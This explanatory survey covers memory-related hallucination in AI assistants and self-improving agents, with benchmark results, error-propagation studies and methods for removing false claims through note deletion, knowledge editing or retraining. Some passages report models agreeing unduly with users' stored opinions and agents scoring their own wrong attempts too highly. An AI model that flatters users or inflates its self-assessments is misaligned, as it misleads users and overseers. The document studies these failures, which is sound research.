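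The benchmark has 1,050 cases of four types. In one type, which includes the number game, an earlier method no longer works. In another, the task changes. In a third, a user has harshly criticised advice that is now correct. The remaining 200 cases use false safety claims planted in the history, so they don't test accurate memories. A judge scored each answer for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency.

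Gemini 3 Flash averaged 85.2% without any history, 60.7% with the whole history, and between 54.7% and 71.2% with four memory systems. Qwen3-30B scored 81.8% without history and between 62.9% and 71.0% with it. Because each question could be answered without the history, memory had far more chances to harm answers than to improve them, so the averages don't show whether it does more harm than good in ordinary use.

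A control experiment makes the cause clearer. Wang and colleagues kept the history but removed the part meant to mislead the model. These are the correctness scores for two types of case, the first of them on a subset:

| Type of case | No history | Harmless history | Misleading history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task changes | 96.9% | 97.7% | 45.3% |
| The user criticised similar advice | 92.3% | 91.1% | 66.4% |

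In one medical case, both histories correctly state that a child must not receive epinephrine because of a rare condition. The question is about a different child, who has a severe allergic reaction but not that condition. With the harmless history, the model recommends epinephrine, the standard treatment. With the history in which the user angrily insulted the assistant for suggesting epinephrine for the first child, the model does not recommend it. The omission is dangerous, but it isn't a hallucination unless the model also claims that the drug is unsafe for the second child.

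In another case, the user wants only a battery voltage, but the model returns it in an elaborate format left over from an earlier task. This lowers the score even though nothing in the answer is false. MemTrapBench shows that accurate memories can cause hallucinations, but its averages also include cases like this one, so they don't show how many hallucinations result.

### Memory in current assistants

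ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep information between conversations. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, such assistants usually store this information as short text and add it to the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. Claude extracts memories at the end of a session, while ChatGPT has been able to extract them after each message.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In 2024, ChatGPT saved individual notes, often because a user asked it to remember something. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats, and in 2026 it made this process the basis of the whole system. The process can update an entry as time passes, for instance to record that a planned trip to Singapore has ended. Without such updates, a user back home in California may get suggestions for take-out in Singapore.

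OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT may use in an answer. ChatGPT searches past chats only when they seem likely to help. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, and some answers show which sources contributed. Both the summary and the list of sources may be incomplete, so a user can't always find the source of a strange answer.

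ChatGPT's memory improved between the 2025 and 2026 versions in OpenAI's own tests. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. Models score higher on these tests when they use relevant memories. The scores don't separate false statements about the user from missing ones, and a model that agreed with a user's stored misconceptions could still score well.

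### What it costs to hold memories back

One remedy is to show the model only memories that resemble the current question. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by raising the minimum similarity score from 0% to 60%. Failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero, and undue agreement fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the strictest filter removed almost all the benefit of memory.

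Filtering was less strict when a language model chose which memories to pass on. Failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use relevant ones rose from 19% to 27%. Undue agreement with the user hardly changed, probably because a user's mistaken belief about, for example, investing is relevant to a question about investing and so passes a relevance filter.

A developer can instead leave the memories in place and tell the model how to use them. In PersistBench, instructions to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced harmful uses but also suppressed helpful ones. A more detailed prompt, which an automated method had refined on examples from the benchmark, balanced the two better. It told the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

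Wang and colleagues' prompt, AdaptiveMem, warns the model about possible traps. It raised scores on MemTrapBench by 11 to 15 points with Gemini 3 Flash but only by 2.5 to 4 points with Qwen3-30B, without lowering any score on LongMemEval. The prompt describes the same four risks that MemTrapBench tests, so it may help less with problems it doesn't describe.

Bensal and colleagues had more success changing what the system stores. They compared a warning that memories may be only opinions with two changes to the stored text. The first gave Mem0 the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, and the second replaced Mem0's entries with summaries of both sides of the conversation. They used a multiple-choice version of the LoCoMo questions to check whether the model still remembered useful facts.

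| Version | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, moral | Right answers on LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of both sides | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries reduced sycophancy most and didn't reduce recall, so a developer doesn't always have to give up useful memories to get more accurate answers. They were about as short as the entries of ordinary memory systems, so extra text can't explain the improvement. However, the method has no way to reconcile a new summary with an old one, so contradictory statements could build up over months of use. The test couldn't reveal this because its conversations had at most four messages per speaker. Including the assistant's replies caused a different problem, because Mem0 often recorded the assistant's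 correction as another of the user's opinions.

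## Do agents that learn from their own notes repeat their mistakes?

Software agents use a language model to carry out tasks such as shopping online, writing code or searching a database. After a task, many of them store the trajectory, which is the record of what the agent did and observed, or a lesson, which is a rule, summary or skill that the model infers from trajectories. When a similar task comes up, the agent reads some of these entries before it starts, then stores the result as well.

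An agent's notes come from its own actions and its explanations of them, whereas memories of a user mostly come from what the user said. The agent's mistakes can therefore recur and spread even if nobody else supplies false information.

### One false lesson, three tasks

Suppose an office agent prepares reports for staff:

1. The agent tries to export a report as a PDF while the export server is briefly down. It sees only "export failed" and stores the lesson "The reporting program can't export PDFs. Send screenshots instead."
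2. Somebody requests another report. The software retrieves the lesson, the agent sends screenshots, and the user accepts them. The software stores the trajectory as a success.
3. For a third report, the software retrieves that successful trajectory, and the agent sends screenshots again. From the two successes, the model infers a new lesson: "Reports with charts have to go out as screenshots."

The memory store now holds two false lessons instead of one, even though one failure followed by two successes looks like learning. Deleting the first lesson would leave the second in place, along with the trajectories behind it. If a colleague asks whether the program can export PDFs, the agent will probably say no, which is a hallucination. One new attempt to export would expose the mistake, but the lesson makes the agent less likely to try.

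*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls the third step error reproduction. A false lesson shapes what the agent does, and the model then infers a similar falsehood from the record of those actions.

### How closely agents follow earlier work

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this loop on three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies types of attack from network data. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples, then worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks.

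The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 behaved the same way. Similar tasks often have similar answers, so this doesn't by itself show that agents copy mistakes. To test this, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced its earlier outputs with correct ones. It immediately did better. When the agent stored every attempt, it fell further behind the version with corrected examples as it completed more tasks, which shows that errors in the stored outputs were causing later errors.

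The table shows how performance depended on what each agent stored. The figures are the percentage of correct answers for hospital records and network attacks, and the percentage of sufficiently accurate paths for driving.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
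| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that the correct answer confirmed | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, minus entries that led to poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing nothing new for two of the agents and made almost no difference for the third. Storing only attempts confirmed as correct helped all three. The researchers checked attempts against the correct answers to imitate careful human review, which most agents in real use don't get.

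Even a poor check can be useful, as it was for the hospital agent. The check was only the model's own signal that it had finished the task. It let in about 1,780 new entries, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of those entries must have been wrong. The agent was still more than twice as accurate as when it stored everything. The excluded attempts were presumably even worse examples, such as code that never produced an answer. In the driving test, however, the agent did worse when a language model approved new entries than when it stored nothing new.

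The last row adds a rule for deleting entries. The software removed an entry if an agent had used it at least five times and the results were poor on average. This can remove correct entries too, because a correct solution to one task may be a bad example for another that only looks similar. The rule also depends on how the results are judged. When a language model judged them, instead of their being checked against the correct answers, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

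Most of the stored entries were unnecessary. When the hospital agent also dropped entries it rarely retrieved, it kept 248 instead of 1,012 and answered 42.9% of questions correctly.

### When agents mark their own work

A working agent usually has to judge its own results. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied systems in which the model scores each attempt and stores the score with it. They found that models scored wrong attempts too highly, and that these attempts then had more influence on later work.

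Suppose a memory holds 90 right attempts and 10 wrong ones. The software retrieves entries at random but favours high scores:

chance of retrieving an entry ∝ e^(score/T)

T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. When T = 0.5 and the model scores attempts accurately, giving 1 to right ones and 0 to wrong ones, wrong attempts make up 1.5% of retrievals. If it scores the wrong attempts 0.8 instead, their share rises to 6.9%.

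Many systems retrieve entries by their similarity to the new task, so scores don't affect which ones appear. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that inflated scores still increase the influence of wrong attempts if the agent sees the scores and trusts high-scoring entries more. The result follows almost directly from that assumption, and it doesn't establish how much more an agent trusts high-scoring entries.

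They also tested an agent on BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries. The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory and 54.0% with memory that it scored itself. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when a correction lowered inflated scores without using the right answers.

Having a stronger model rescore the attempts didn't solve the problem, because its errors still tended to match the original ones. As with factuality training, a second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. For a database query, the second check could be running the code.

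This also helps explain why systems that judge themselves can report good results. ReasoningBank, for example, extracts strategies from attempts that the model itself classifies as successes or failures. Asadolahi and colleagues accept its reported gains and argue that self-scored memory works as long as answers that look right usually are right. The office agent's screenshots would pass such a test, since the user accepted them.

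### Trajectories or lessons?

A trajectory can contain mistakes, but it records what happened. A lesson also contains the model's explanation, which may be wrong or apply only to the original task. But a good lesson is short and saves the agent from working out the same strategy again.

Wang and colleagues compared the two on three benchmarks that run entirely in text. ALFWorld simulates household chores, WebShop simulates online shopping, and ScienceWorld sets elementary science experiments. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. These are the percentages of test tasks that it completed after the tenth round, averaged over the three benchmarks:

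| What the agent kept | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| Trajectories | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Lessons | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Both | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
| Trajectories, with temporary lessons | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

Memory usually helped, despite the paper's title. The three kinds of permanent memory in the middle rows did better than no memory in 26 of 27 comparisons across the models and benchmarks. The exception was Llama on ScienceWorld, where keeping both trajectories and lessons lowered the success rate from 9.4% to 7.2%.

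Stored lessons were less useful than stored trajectories on average, but this depended on the model. Adding lessons to trajectories lowered Llama's score by 10 percentage points and raised Gemma's by about 2. Llama, which was the weakest model without memory, may have written worse lessons or been worse at recognising when they applied. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each model wrote the lessons it later used.

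The last row of the table is the researchers' own method, Anti-Persistence. For each new task, the software retrieves up to five similar trajectories. It either gives them to the agent directly or first asks the model to turn them into advice, which can describe actions that worked, set out a plan or warn against earlier mistakes. The software usually picks whichever option worked best on similar tasks. After the task, it keeps the trajectory and the result but discards the advice. The method averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for stored trajectories and 10.2 for stored lessons.

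Anti-Persistence also chooses among several kinds of advice, so its lead over stored lessons doesn't come only from discarding lessons. A second experiment better isolates the effect of discarding them. In both versions, the agent used new advice for the current task, but in one the software also stored that advice for later.

| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
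| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the advice was better in all four cases. With stored advice, Llama did slightly worse on ALFWorld than it had without any memory (29.3%). A likely reason is that the model writes temporary advice for the new task and can leave out whatever doesn't apply. The office agent, for instance, would see that exporting failed once, months ago, and might try again. But it would also see two successful deliveries of screenshots. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still return through trajectories in this way.

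The ranking may partly depend on task order. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested two other memory-based methods several times and found large differences between runs. When the tasks came in random order, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. Wang and colleagues made their comparison fairer by giving every method the same training tasks and averaging three runs, but differences of two or three points, such as Gemma's gain from keeping both kinds of entry, could easily be due to chance.

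### Do bad lessons lead to more bad lessons?

To see whether errors reproduce, Wang and colleagues traced each new lesson back to its "parents", the stored lessons the agent had seen when it produced the trajectories behind the new one. They flagged a lesson as bad if test tasks that used it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with at least one bad parent were bad more often than lessons without one. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

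This pattern is what we would see if agents reproduced their errors, but differences in task difficulty could also produce it. Suppose that heating food is harder than finding a lamp. Lessons about heating will appear mostly in hard tasks, so the researchers will flag many of them even if the advice is sound. New lessons about heating will come from trajectories in which the agent saw the old ones, so parent and child lessons will both tend to be flagged. Wang and colleagues say they found an association, not a cause. They don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they didn't check the published totals against the original records.

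The 55-point difference compares how often the lessons in two groups are bad. It doesn't measure how many further false claims each lesson causes, so it isn't a carry-over rate either. A lesson can also lower the success rate without containing anything false.

A small controlled test shows the immediate effect of a wrong lesson more clearly. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, with a correct procedure in one skill and an incorrect procedure in the other. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted the same 30 tasks and succeeded in 23% without any skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. That is about five more tasks with the correct skills and about one fewer with the incorrect ones. The agent may have noticed when the wrong procedure failed, but it also failed most of the tasks without any skills, so its success rate had little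 room to fall.

On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 review each new lesson before it was stored raised the success rate with stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the lessons that passed this review to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Apparently, a lesson can pass a strong model's review and still be a poor guide to the next task.

### Lessons from bad luck

The office agent's first lesson came from a chance server outage. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how often models learn too much from chance events. In each of 256 invented scenarios, an agent regularly does a job with one of two tools, and a log shows how reliable each tool is. In one scenario, the better tool has worked in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other tool's 60.4%.

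A model read about one run, which had either succeeded or failed by chance, and wrote a lesson using ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the last run and one memory entry, and chose a tool for the next run. Nakayashiki tested 11 models. These are the average percentages of cases in which they chose the worse tool:

| What happened in the last run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant entry |
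|---|---|---|
| The better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| The worse tool succeeded by chance | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Unlucky failures therefore misled the models far more than lucky successes did. One possible reason, which Nakayashiki didn't test, is that ReasoningBank uses separate instructions after a failure. The model has to work out why the attempt failed and how to prevent this in future, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. After a lucky success, the log already contains a reason to avoid the worse tool.

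Models differed widely from the average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after an unlucky failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Part of the average also comes from cases that aren't clear mistakes. In half of the scenarios, the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so a recent failure could reasonably suggest that the tool was still broken. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in those scenarios, but only about 4 points in the half that included the statement.

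Two changes to the writing instructions helped. Asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after success and failure, with an explicit option to change nothing, lowered it to 3.1%. Nakayashiki didn't test whether these changes also stop an agent from learning that a tool really has broken.

A bad choice of tool isn't a hallucination, and the lesson behind it may not be false. In three examples in Nakayashiki, the lesson recommends switching tools after an error, which is reasonable advice during a run. The model then applied it at the start of the next run, when no error had occurred. But all the models could check the lesson against a reliable log. An agent without such a log, like the one in the office, might be misled more often.

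### False notes that survive contrary evidence

An agent can also keep a false note when the correct information is in front of it. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined old records of a GPT-3.5 Turbo agent attempting ALFWorld tasks with Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a short reflection after each failure and reads it before trying again. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though it saw the correct instructions at the start of every attempt.

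Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation. They looked at 50 tasks in which the agent had failed at least once, and found 16 in which at least half of the later reflections nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on those tasks mentioned the right object. These counts come closer to measuring false statements than a success rate does, but a reflection that doesn't mention the right object, such as "I should have searched the drawers first", may still be true.

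To test whether the notes were harmful, the researchers repeated the 16 tasks without them. The agent solved two tasks at the first attempt, which had taken seven and eight attempts with the notes. It still hadn't solved the other 14 after ten attempts, so bad notes weren't its only problem. The original results are also unclear, because the paper reports that the agent solved none of the tasks with the notes but lists between 2 and 14 attempts needed to solve each one. These attempts add up to exactly 121, which suggests that the agent wrote a reflection after each failure until it succeeded. If so, it eventually solved most of the tasks despite its notes, which may have helped with some of them.

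More specific feedback seems to make reflections better. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and near-copies were common in 32% and 82%, respectively, of the tasks that needed reflections. In a set of programming problems, where tests show which input gave the wrong result, the figure was 17%. In its original evaluation, Reflexion solved 91% of those problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflections.

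Dixit and colleagues therefore wrote a program that picks out failed actions from the trajectory and gives them to the model before it writes a reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%. Some of this increase may come from the new prompt, which repeats the task description. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than without any notes.

Reflexion adds new notes without changing the old ones. Other agents keep one running summary and rewrite it after every step, so the model can regularly correct it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows two false claims through such a summary, which placed the agent in the bathroom and listed an unknown substance in a metal pot. The agent then saw that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The model corrected the location but repeated the claim about the pot in later versions, even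 though the agent kept seeing an empty pot.

After several more rewrites, the claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared, but the model never stated that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the location became wrong again. Rewriting can therefore preserve a false claim, correct it, bring it back or lose it, and a true claim could get lost in the same way. Choi and colleagues selected this one case afterwards from the records of a model with 3 billion weights, so it doesn't show how often these things happen.

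### What success rates leave out

Most of these experiments count completed tasks, which is a better measure of hallucination for some tasks than for others. When the hospital agent fails a question about a patient, it has usually made a false statement, although its code may have crashed before it gave an answer. A wrong label for a network attack is also a false statement. But when the driving agent plans a bad path or the shopping agent buys the wrong shirt, it may not have claimed anything.

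An agent can also succeed while believing something false, as the office agent does when it sends screenshots. Its success rate would look perfect after the first task, and more practice would only add to its evidence for the false belief. Agents can also fail even when they correctly identify what they need. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the 16 household tasks with GPT-4o mini, its reflections always named the right object, but it solved only two tasks.

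Choi and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared ways of training a model to write better summaries. The best one raised the average score on new ScienceWorld tasks from 45.2 to 49.0. The same weights wrote the summaries and chose the actions, so the gain may have come from better decisions instead of more accurate summaries. The researchers didn't count false claims in the summaries before and after training.

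A more direct test would compare every stored claim with the state of the simulated world after each round. In ALFWorld or ScienceWorld, a program could do much of this because the simulator records where each object is. The test would also have to count the true claims that survive, since an agent that erased its whole memory would have no false notes left. To measure the carry-over rate directly, researchers could then plant a single false claim in one copy of the memory, leave another copy unchanged, and count how many more false claims the first copy contains in later rounds.

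## Is a false claim easier to remove from memory or from the weights?

Suppose a model invents the claim that Ana Ruiz, the museum director from the earlier example, was born in Lisbon, when she was born in Lima. An assistant saves the claim as a note, and a developer trains the next model on text that contains it. Somebody then notices the mistake and wants to remove it from both the note and the new model's weights.

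The note is easier to remove, because a person can search for "Lisbon" and delete the entry. The trained model has no such entry, and the weights that make "Lisbon" a likely answer to questions about Ruiz's birthplace also help produce its answers about many other people. But deleting the note doesn't undo later work the assistant based on it.

### What remains after the note is gone

Before anyone deletes the note, the assistant may have written a summary that calls Ruiz "the museum's Portuguese director" and a plan to invite the Portuguese ambassador to her first exhibition. Neither mentions Lisbon, so a search for the city misses both. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that users of current services can delete prompts, sessions or remembered facts, but not everything a model has derived from them. It proposes tracking which earlier messages each new one depends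 on, so that software can delete the derived text too.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a system that follows such links but deletes nothing. If new evidence showed that Ruiz was born in Lima, the system would mark the Lisbon note as superseded, the summary as needing verification and the plan as a historical record. Keeping old entries suits facts that change over time, because the assistant can still answer questions about the past. When a language model rewrote outdated entries instead, accuracy on those questions was 42%. The Lisbon note was never true, so the main reason to keep it would be to trace what came from it.

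In a test with 100 invented cases and 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Removing its check for questions that assume something outdated raised errors on those questions from 3 to 50 out of 100. Removing the link-following step had a much smaller effect, raising errors from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). But each case had only six memories, so the model nearly always received the new evidence even without following the links. In a store with thousands of entries, it might receive only the summary about the Portuguese director, and following the links could matter more.

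Wang and colleagues also supplied the links by hand. Software could instead record what the model read before it wrote each entry, but *MemShift* (2026) notes that such a record only approximates the real dependencies. If the Lisbon note happened to be in the prompt when the assistant wrote an entry about the museum's opening hours, the software would flag that entry too.

An error in memory is easier to correct when the memory also keeps the original material. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), researchers led models into a mistake on tasks with known answers, condensed the conversation into a short memory, then told the models about the mistake without giving the right answer. The models recovered when the memory contained the material needed to redo the task, but when it contained only the wrong conclusion they repeated it, and stronger models did no better.

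A deleted claim can also return from outside the store. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) removed false details from articles that models had written, but outside material in the experiment still contained them. The details reappeared in later articles, at least once attributed to a source.

### Do models act on corrections?

Someone could also leave the Lisbon note in place and add a correction. Memory products often register explicit corrections, as Mem0 and LangMem did in Kwon's tests, but have much more trouble with corrections that a user only implies.

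*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. The researchers then asked three kinds of question. The first was whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumed that the user still does and asked for a bicycle maintenance plan. The third asked for a commuting plan for the week, without mentioning the bicycle or the leg. The table shows the percentage of responses that took account of the change.

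| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

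Even Gemini usually accepted an outdated assumption when the question contained one. Not all of these failures are hallucinations, since a bicycle maintenance plan can be accurate even if the bicycle's owner can't ride. But a model that accepts the assumption may well state it as fact.

LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but the model still failed 99% of those, so retrieval wasn't the main problem. When LightMem stored new information, it often found the outdated entry as well, but marked only 3.3% of these entries for an update. CUPMem, the researchers' own system, checks whether older entries still hold as soon as new information arrives. This helped most with false assumptions and much less with ordinary requests. All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, so the scores are weak evidence about memory in current assistants.

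A false claim can still influence a model's predictions after the text explicitly corrects it. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested models on texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In a control text, Thursday was the day of a dinner instead. In eight of nine models, the probability of Thursday relative to Monday was about 2 to 10 times as high after the correction text as after the control. This ratio measures the old claim's remaining influence rather than an error rate, since Monday could still be the most likely answer.

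Editing a false memory entry is safer than contradicting it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that telling an agent to edit its notes worked better than taking back a claim in conversation. With two such instructions, later failures fell from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent program and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, although about three quarters of the saved claims stayed in the notes. The study measured undue agreement with users, which includes more than false statements.

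Ignoring the conversation history removes genuine corrections along with false claims. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two small models answered questions again without the earlier conversation. The number of cases in which a false claim persisted fell from 2 to 0 out of 200. But in a separate set of 200 cases where the conversation contained a genuine correction, the number of right answers fell from 163 to 0.

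### Changing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing tries to change a single association in the weights without retraining the whole model. A well-known method called ROME works on one part of a middle layer. When the model reads the end of the name "Ana Ruiz", this part receives a list of numbers, the key k, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. The result, Wk, helps to make "Lisbon" the likely answer. ROME looks for a list v that would make "Lima" likely instead, then changes the matrix so that the same key produces v. In simplified form,

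new W = W + (v − Wk) × kᵀ / (k · k)

Here k · k is the key's overlap with itself, the sum of its squared numbers. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. But the edit also affects names with similar keys, which is the kind of interference that Kaplan and colleagues found. For another name, with key k′:

change for the other name = (v − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

If the ratio of the two overlaps is 0.2, the other name gets a fifth of the change intended for Ruiz. The full formula reduces the effect on common keys but can't eliminate it. MEMIT, a later method, spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once.

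Many tests of knowledge editing include questions the model could already answer. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B correctly answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three common test sets before any edit. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, uses only questions a model got wrong before editing. They tried seven methods on about 2,000 hallucinations from each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Five of the methods change or add weights. ICE puts the correct fact in the prompt, and GRACE keeps corrections in a separate table that the model uses as it runs.

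| Measure | What it would test for Ruiz | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Does the model now answer "Lima"? | ICE and GRACE did best. One fine-tuning method scored about 60% on two models, after nearly 100% on older tests |
| Generalization | Does it also do so when the question has another form? | Only ICE clearly helped; GRACE made models worse than before the edit |
| Portability | Does it say that she was born in Peru? | ICE helped slightly at best; most other methods made models worse |
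| Locality | Does it still give the same answer about which museum she runs? | On two of the models, five methods left fewer than 40% of such answers unchanged |
| Robustness | Does it keep to "Lima" when the user objects? | ICE and GRACE did badly; ROME and MEMIT held up on two of the models |

The locality result is the most worrying for hallucination, because an edit that corrects one statement about Ruiz could make several others false. But the measure counts changed answers, and some of the original answers may have been wrong. The models tested were also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

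Other tests confirm that an edit often fails to change the model's answers about facts that follow from it. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), a model edited to give the musician Prince a new sibling should also change its answer about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. *SUIT* (2025) made 100 single edits about well-known subjects with each of three methods, and all three methods scored zero on questions of this kind. That result is so uniform that flaws in the questions may partly explain it. The methods scored 26% to 50% on questions such as the new sibling's profession. An edited model could therefore say that Ruiz was born in Lima but that the museum's director was born in Lisbon.

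Even the direct answer can be less reliable than the usual tests of edits suggest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared those tests with more realistic conditions, and ROME's success rate on one set of questions fell from 95.5% to 58.5%.

Repeated edits can damage the whole model. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), after 2,000 edits made one after another with either MEMIT or a newer method, AlphaEdit, the edits no longer worked reliably and the model's general language ability dropped sharply. A single batch of 10,000 edits still worked, so a developer with many corrections should apply them together. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the damage to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices. General abilities depend on these directions, and repeated edits gradually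 disrupt them.

Newer methods seem to keep working through more edits. Zhang and colleagues protected those directions and largely preserved the model's general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) edits different layers for different facts and gives examples of edits that still work after 20,000 have been made. *EngramEdit* (2026) confines its edits to a separate store of short word sequences, and the edited model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. The developers of each method ran these tests themselves, and general scores don't measure how many new false statements the edits caused.

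Teaching a correction through stories may also help the model with facts that the correction implies. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains the model on stories that contain the new fact and on questions that require reasoning with it. Over five batches of edits, the model's performance on earlier edits declined only modestly, and its score on the MMLU exams didn't fall.

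### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer who saved the weights before training on the false claim can return to that checkpoint, correct the data and train again. The new model then has no association between Ruiz and Lisbon from the old data. But the developer must repeat all the later training, which takes far more compute than an edit. The corrected data must also leave out texts that call Ruiz Portuguese, or the model may learn the same error from them. Even then, a model that has learned nothing about her birthplace may guess Lisbon.

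Continuing to train from the current weights takes less compute than starting over, but the earlier training can still affect the result. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained Qwen models on false statements about a capital city and then on true ones. It also gave the same training on true statements to models that had not been trained on the false ones.

| Models after corrective training | Prefer the true capital | Accuracy in a game that uses the fact |
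|---|---|---|
| Previously trained on false statements | 96.4–100% | 6.5–17.1% |
| Never trained on them | not given here | 82.9–94.5% |

The first group could state the right capital but couldn't use it to make decisions. This doesn't prove that they still relied on the false one, because they also did badly on questions whose right answer is the same whichever capital a model relies on. They scored 39.1% on these questions, compared with 86.1% for the second group. Learning a falsehood and then its correction may have damaged their ability to use the fact. The results for Llama were less clear, because even models without the false training ended below 80% in the game.

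### When a correct note contradicts the weights

A developer can also leave the weights alone and store a note that Ruiz was born in Lima. ICE works this way, and in Huang and colleagues' tests it corrected more hallucinations than any method that changed the weights. Models therefore usually follow a correct note over what they learned in training, though they may stop following the note when a user objects.

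Models don't always follow the text they are given. In *Harmful Factuality* (EACL 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which the text is false and the model has learned the truth. They changed names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise them. If a text called Confucius an American philosopher, for example, a model might write that he was Chinese. That is true, but still a faithfulness hallucination, because the summary misreports the text.

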